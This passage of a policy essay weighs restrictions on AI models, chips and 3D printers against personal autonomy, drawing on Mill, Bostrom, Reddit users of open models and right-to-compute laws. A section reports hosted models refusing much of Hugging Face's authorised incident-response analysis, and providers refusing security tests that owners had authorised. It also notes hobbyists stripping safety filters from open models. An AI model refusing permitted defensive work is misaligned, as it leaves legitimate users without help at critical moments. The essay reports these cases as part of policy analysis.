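Memory is the main limit on what people can run. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes can hold a model of roughly 60 billion parameters stored at half a byte each, while Kimi K3 is more than 40 times larger. Home users therefore have to wait for developers to fit similar abilities into smaller models, which developers are deliberately doing. Gomes cites Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026 with compressed versions for people's own machines.

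A government could lengthen the wait only by restricting the graphics cards people buy for games or by stopping developers from publishing small models. The current and proposed limits do neither. A single gaming card is far below the 16-chip limit, and many small models fall below the computing thresholds that trigger the strictest duties under the European Union's AI Act. Chip controls can therefore slow the development of the next generation of models and help governments supervise whoever runs the largest ones, but they have almost no effect on a person who uses a small model at home.

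## What restrictions cost in personal autonomy

Chip controls have little effect on someone who runs a small AI model at home, so a government that wants to control that person has to use rules that apply closer to the home. Even when these rules work, they reduce personal autonomy, which is the ability to choose and act without needing permission or being watched, and most of the people they affect would never have harmed anyone.

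### Four freedoms

Restrictions on a tool can limit four freedoms: to use it without asking anybody, to use it unobserved, to alter it, and to avoid depending on a gatekeeper. Altering a tool includes retraining a model or replacing a printer's firmware. A gatekeeper is a company or official who can later withdraw the tool or change how it works. A rule can take away one of these freedoms and leave the others, so the loss of autonomy is easier to judge when each is considered separately.

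Almost anyone can open an account to use a hosted AI model, but the provider can read the user's requests, keeps the weights to itself and can end the service. A driver, by contrast, needs a licence but can repair the car and usually travels unobserved.

| Control | Use without asking | Use unobserved | Alter the tool | Avoid a gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User licensing: permit to buy or use | Lost, even for people who qualify | Reduced, since officials know who has the tool | Kept, unless the permit sets conditions | Lost if officials can revoke the permit |
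| Hardware: printer that blocks gun files | Reduced, since software must approve each print | Kept if the check runs at home, lost if it runs on a company's server | Largely lost | Reduced, since owners need the maker's updates |
| Hardware: limits on AI chips | Kept below the threshold | Kept below the threshold | Kept | Reduced for people who have to rent computers |
| Files: ban on having or sharing a blueprint | Lost for that design | Reduced if police search for copies | Lost for that design | Kept for everything else |
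| Files: developer must withhold model weights | Kept if a hosted version exists | Lost | Lost | Lost |

A rule on developers (the last row) doesn't forbid users from doing anything, so its effect on their autonomy is easy to overlook. They can still use the model, but only on the provider's computers and on its terms. A permit to download a model and run it privately could leave its holder with more autonomy.

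A printer lock slightly limits what every printer owner can do, while a blueprint ban affects only the few people who want the file but limits them much more.

### From the harm principle to punishing misuse

Most arguments for letting people use their tools without interference go back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that the state may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. The same argument can be applied to AI models and 3D printers.

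1. Adults may use general-purpose tools as they like unless they harm others.
2. A restriction imposed in advance burdens every user because of what a few might do.
3. The state cannot enforce a restriction inside people's homes without monitoring them.
4. Punishing misuse burdens only the people who commit it.
5. The state should therefore punish misuse and leave the tools alone.

Mill himself did not go quite that far. He opposed banning the sale of poisons, which people can use for murder but also for useful purposes. He also opposed making every buyer get a doctor's certificate, because this would make lawful purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. But he accepted a rule that sellers record the buyer's name, address and stated purpose. Buyers could no longer buy anonymously, but they would not need permission. He also warned that governments can abuse a power to prevent crime far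 more easily than a power to punish it.

The second premise is true of almost every precaution, including airport searches. It counts against a restriction only if the burden is too large for the good the restriction does, and that depends on the evidence about each one. The background check on gun kits, for example, burdened few people who had no interest in guns.

The third premise is only partly true. A state would have to inspect private computers to find out who runs a downloaded model. A check at the point of sale requires no such inspection, and American handgun permits seem to have saved lives without home inspections. A printer lock can also work without reporting to anyone. The premise is strongest for files, because people can copy them without going through a shop.

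The fourth premise understates the burden of punishment. If police can't trace a gun to its first buyer, they may have to question and search more people, including innocent ones, to find out who fired it.

### Cars, medicines and harm that nobody can undo

Critics of the argument point out that free societies already license driving and restrict many medicines. Licences can be compatible with a free life, but these examples differ from a licence for a home computer. A driving licence generally applies to public roads, where a bad driver endangers strangers, and a farmer can usually drive on private land without one. The driving test is also public, and an examiner cannot fail candidates for where they plan to go. The June 2026 order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models did not let them qualify by passing a test.

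Prescription rules partly protect patients from their own mistakes, which Mill's principle does not allow as a reason for restricting adults. The rules on antibiotics are easier to justify under the principle, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Pharmacists enforce these rules at the counter, and nobody checks patients' homes afterwards. Both examples therefore support permits for tools sold in shops or used in public better than they support permits for files.

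A second objection is that punishment comes too late for some harms, such as a pandemic. Punishment works by deterring people, locking up offenders, and sometimes making them pay. None of this helps much if the offender expects to die, lives beyond the reach of the police, or causes a disaster too large for any sentence to make up for. The objection is much weaker for a single stolen password or a fake review.

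Victims lose autonomy too. Someone who is shot, or whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, has lost more control over their life than a hobbyist who waits three weeks for a background check. Mill's principle does not favour the owner of the tool over the person the owner harms. But this objection justifies only restrictions that prevent misuse. If nearly everyone a rule blocks finds another way to get the tool, the rule takes some freedom from lawful users and gives victims almost no protection.

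### Easy nukes and licensed presses

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that physicists had discovered an easy way to release nuclear energy, so that anyone could build a bomb from everyday materials. Punishing misuse would fail in this case, which he calls "easy nukes". If one person in ten million would destroy a city in a given year, a world of 8 billion people would lose 800 cities a year. A threat of punishment that deterred 99% of the attackers would still leave 8 cities destroyed each year.

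Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing crimes and governing itself globally. For example, he suggested that better tools for home biology might let anyone with basic training kill millions. In a 2021 essay for Aeon, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe called the hypothesis an open question, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

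The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018) that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules written for an extreme and unlikely scenario may work badly in ordinary ones. The lack of a trend is somewhat reassuring but not conclusive, because a single discovery could put a far more destructive weapon within small groups' reach without any gradual rise beforehand.

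The easy nukes thought experiment also gives weak support to the restrictions that governments have tried. A permit that stopped 90% of would-be bombers would still leave 80 cities destroyed a year. Only near-total enforcement would be enough, and Bostrom considered what that might involve, including wearable devices that record everyone all the time. The thought experiment therefore justifies either a far heavier burden than any law on AI or printing now imposes, or a temporary restriction that gives people time to build defences. It is a poor justification for a permanent rule that many people can evade.

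The opposite case is a state that licenses printing presses. Pamphlets can cause serious harm by spreading lies or inciting riots, and licensing might prevent some of it. But the officials who grant licences would have an interest in refusing their critics, and readers would lose books they never knew about. England had such a system under an act of 1662, which required approval before printing, limited the number of master printers and allowed searches for illegal presses. Parliament let the act lapse in 1695. Writers could still be prosecuted for seditious libel, sometimes harshly, but they no longer needed approval before publishing. Communist Romania later revived the idea by requiring people to register typewriters.

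An AI model resembles a printing press in some uses and a weapons laboratory in others. People write, argue and learn with it, so requiring a licence for the whole model gives officials some control over ordinary speech. A narrower rule can restrict only the dangerous uses. If a developer removes text about biological threats from the training data, users cannot get that knowledge from the model, but they need no permission, nobody monitors them, and they can alter everything else. Where this works, it restricts autonomy far less than a licence does.

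### Where the balance tips

The formula for harm prevented can be set against the burden on lawful users. A restriction is worth its cost if

H × c × (1 − d) > L × b

where L is the number of lawful users it affects and b is what it costs each of them in a year. Suppose that a million people own locked printers and each would pay $10 a year to be free of the lock, a total of $10 million. If the lock blocks half of would-be gun-makers (c = 0.5) and half of those find another gun (d = 0.5), it prevents a quarter of the harm. It is then worthwhile only if printed guns would otherwise do more than $40 million of harm a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so that is about three deaths. If 90% found another gun, the figure would be about 15 deaths.

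All the numbers except the value of a death are invented, and b is the hardest to settle. Someone who never changes a printer's firmware may put it at zero. Someone who sees the lock as the start of a system of surveillance may put it at $100, which would raise the two figures to about 31 and 154 deaths. Others refuse to name a price because they regard freedom from prior permission as a right that the state may not trade for small gains in safety, though most of them would still make an exception for easy nukes.

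Supporters of restriction tend to fear strangers with dangerous tools, while opponents fear officials or companies that keep lists of users. Mistakes in either direction are hard to reverse, because nobody can recall published weights, and a government that has built a system for monitoring home computers may find other uses for it.

Restrictions are easier to justify when one misuse could kill very many people, when the rule can be enforced at shops or companies, and when few lawful users need the restricted thing. They are harder to justify when the harm is limited and police can find the offender, or when enforcement would mean watching everybody. By this reasoning, serial numbers on gun kits are easy to defend, and a permit for running a small AI model at home is very hard to defend. Limits on publishing model weights fall between these cases, and whether they are justified depends mostly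 on how dangerous the particular model is.

### Why people run their own models

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied what users of open models value. They analysed r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum where people discuss running AI models on their own computers. They used software to group more than 52,000 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 by topic, then closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

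Members repeatedly complained about depending on a provider. One said that unannounced changes to a hosted model had broken their work, and another got wildly different answers to the same request. Members also wanted privacy. One used a model in therapy, where patients' words had to stay on the therapist's own machine, and another did not want to send code or personal data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data".

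Members also wanted to alter models. Many disliked the "paternalistic" filters of commercial services, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used versions without these filters for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things. Lee and colleagues point out that AI safety research treats the removal of safeguards as a danger of open models, while these users choose open models partly because they can remove them. Removing safeguards can be dangerous or useful depending on the user, so a rule that prevents it also restricts people who remove them to write horror stories.

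Saving money was a less consistent motive. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest provider. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years to pay for itself. Members also complained that open models were hard to install and generally less capable, particularly in languages other than English.

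The study explains why these people value open models but not how many others do. Everyone in it was already interested in running models, the researchers chose the threads with the most comments, and one person did all the coding. The study does not report what share of members held each view. But the members accepted weaker models and a good deal of trouble to get control and privacy, which suggests that they value these freedoms in practice.

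The members had little sympathy for regulation. They made the futility argument that bad actors would exist whether or not models were available. They also expected a ban to create a black market in which people download files from sources less trustworthy than Hugging Face, and a tampered file can harm the person who runs it. Some members believed that companies publish weights partly to make later laws pointless.

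### When a hosted model refuses

The most cited recent example of dependence on a gatekeeper comes from Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to use leading hosted models to analyse the records of a July attack on the company's systems. This meant sending the models large amounts of the attacker's material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work.

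Hugging Face then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. The stolen credentials mentioned in the records also stayed inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

The company gains from the popularity of open models, but it wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and said it was sending its feedback to the providers. The case shows that a filter designed for the general public can fail a legitimate user at a bad moment, but not how often that happens. A small firm without suitable computers or staff could not have done the same.

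*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that commercial providers regularly refuse security tests that the system's owner has authorised in writing. The firm uses open models for confidential material that cannot leave its own systems, and for work that a court or regulator may later want to check, which needs a model that doesn't change without notice.

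The firm's preferred remedy is tiered access, in which providers give vetted professionals a less restricted model and hold them accountable for its use. That would have helped Hugging Face get its answers, but it restores only part of what an open model offers, because the professional would still have to apply, and the provider would still see the work and could still withdraw the model. Those conditions may be acceptable for incident response but may not be for legally privileged documents.

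### A check on every print

Objections to blocking technology in 3D printers involve the same freedoms, though there a program decides what is allowed. Schneier put his criticism under the heading of surveillance and referred readers to the writer Cory Doctorow, who argued in a 2011 talk that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones a government dislikes. Doctorow said that in practice such attempts end with hidden software that watches what owners do and stops them from removing it.

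How much a printer lock reduces its owner's privacy and freedom depends on its design. A check on a company's server exposes what every owner makes. A check that runs on the owner's computer and reports to nobody takes away little privacy, and its main harms are false alarms and the loss of freedom to change the firmware. Legislators could protect privacy by requiring the check to run on the owner's computer and forbidding manufacturers to keep records of refused files. The freedom to change the firmware is harder to protect, since a lock that resists determined gun-makers also obstructs lawful repairs.

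### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want governments to have to justify restrictions on computing. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first such law. If a state or local restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes infringes rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". That wording resembles the strictest test American courts apply to limits on constitutional rights.

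The definitions are broad. Computing resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, and the government actions covered include permits and tests. A state permit requirement for running a model at home would therefore have to pass the legal test. A requirement to put locks on 3D printers might too, since a printer contains a computer and processes data, but no court appears to have decided such a case.

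The act also lists some interests that count as compelling, including stopping fraud and protecting people, "especially minors", from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes. Companies that use AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, must write a risk management policy. An earlier version of the act would have required them to be able to shut the AI system down.

Supporters see the main effect of such a law as a change in who has to justify themselves. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, says it "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government". Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that campaigns for these laws, give the example of a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server. They want to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity,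 and they compare computers to the printing press. The comparison is fair for writing and research, but it leaves out the possibility that some computing task is so dangerous that waiting for harmful conduct would be a mistake.

The act protects less than its name suggests. It does not bind the federal government, which imposed the June 2026 order and the chip controls, and it does not bind companies, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. It is also an ordinary law, so a later Montana legislature could repeal it.

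Other states have moved slowly, and Montana's appears to be the only such act in force.

| State | Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Constitutional amendment | House killed it on 7 January 2026 |
| New Hampshire | Ordinary law | House passed it on 11 March 2026; Senate sent it for further study on 14 May |
| Ohio | Ordinary law | Committee approved it; full House had not passed it by August 2026 |
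| South Carolina | Ordinary law | In a House committee in March 2026 |
| Idaho | Ordinary law | Failed in committee |

The New Hampshire entries come from LegiScan's *Relating to the right to compute* (2026) and the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The amendment would have been the strongest protection, since legislators could not have overridden it with an ordinary law. The Ohio House's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* and the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2026) record progress elsewhere. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the Ohio bill as introduced would extend the test to limits on developing and deploying computing resources, as well as on having and using them.

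Legislatures have been much more willing to regulate AI than to limit their own power to regulate it. Twenty-nine states had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports critics' fear that the laws will mainly benefit large corporations by making it harder for states and towns to regulate AI projects such as data centres. Montana's act lets officials take action against nuisances that data centres cause, but it protects any lawful owner of computing resources, whether a family with a home server or a company with a warehouse full of chips. A law meant only to protect personal autonomy could have been limited to individuals and small organisations.

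### Whether licensing concentrates power

Opponents of licensing argue that it would favour the largest AI companies. Big developers can afford lawyers, tests and paperwork that small teams cannot, and they may help write the rules. Brookings warns that if a handful of closed providers dominated American AI, power would be too concentrated and the companies might gain undue influence over their regulators. ALEC also warns in its 2026 policy guide that broad licensing could make it harder for new firms to enter the market, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

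The charge has some historical support. England's press licensing relied on the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers, which policed illegal printing and profited from its monopoly. When the House of Commons refused to renew the licensing act in 1695, its complaints included the monopoly and searches of people's houses.

The usual reply is that a rule can apply only above a certain level of capability. Anthropic proposes compulsory safety tests for models above such a threshold, with smaller developers exempt. Mishcon de Reya calls this "the right structure" but adds that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. Anthropic could also afford the tests more easily than most of its open-weight competitors.

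Exempting small developers from testing is difficult because a published model's danger depends on what it can do, and a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large firm's. An exemption based on company size could let a dangerous model escape testing, while one based on capability will leave more small developers needing tests as strong models become cheaper to train. A government could ease the problem by publishing the standard and paying for the tests itself, so that small teams have to pass the same test as large ones without needing the same budget.

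A second reply is that AI is already concentrated. A few American companies owned most of the world's AI computing power before any general licensing system existed. Members of r/LocalLLaMA acknowledged that individuals could no longer build leading models on their own and depended on large companies to release them. Licensing would therefore increase concentration among developers of the best models by less than its critics suggest.

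Once a company publishes its model's weights, thousands of firms and individuals can run and adapt the model without its agreement, and rival hosts can compete to offer it. If a rule keeps the weights private, the developer decides who may use the model, at what price and for which purposes. A regulator that restricts publication could limit this power by requiring the developer to serve all lawful customers on published terms, give reasons when it cuts someone off, and let them appeal, though the developer would still control access.
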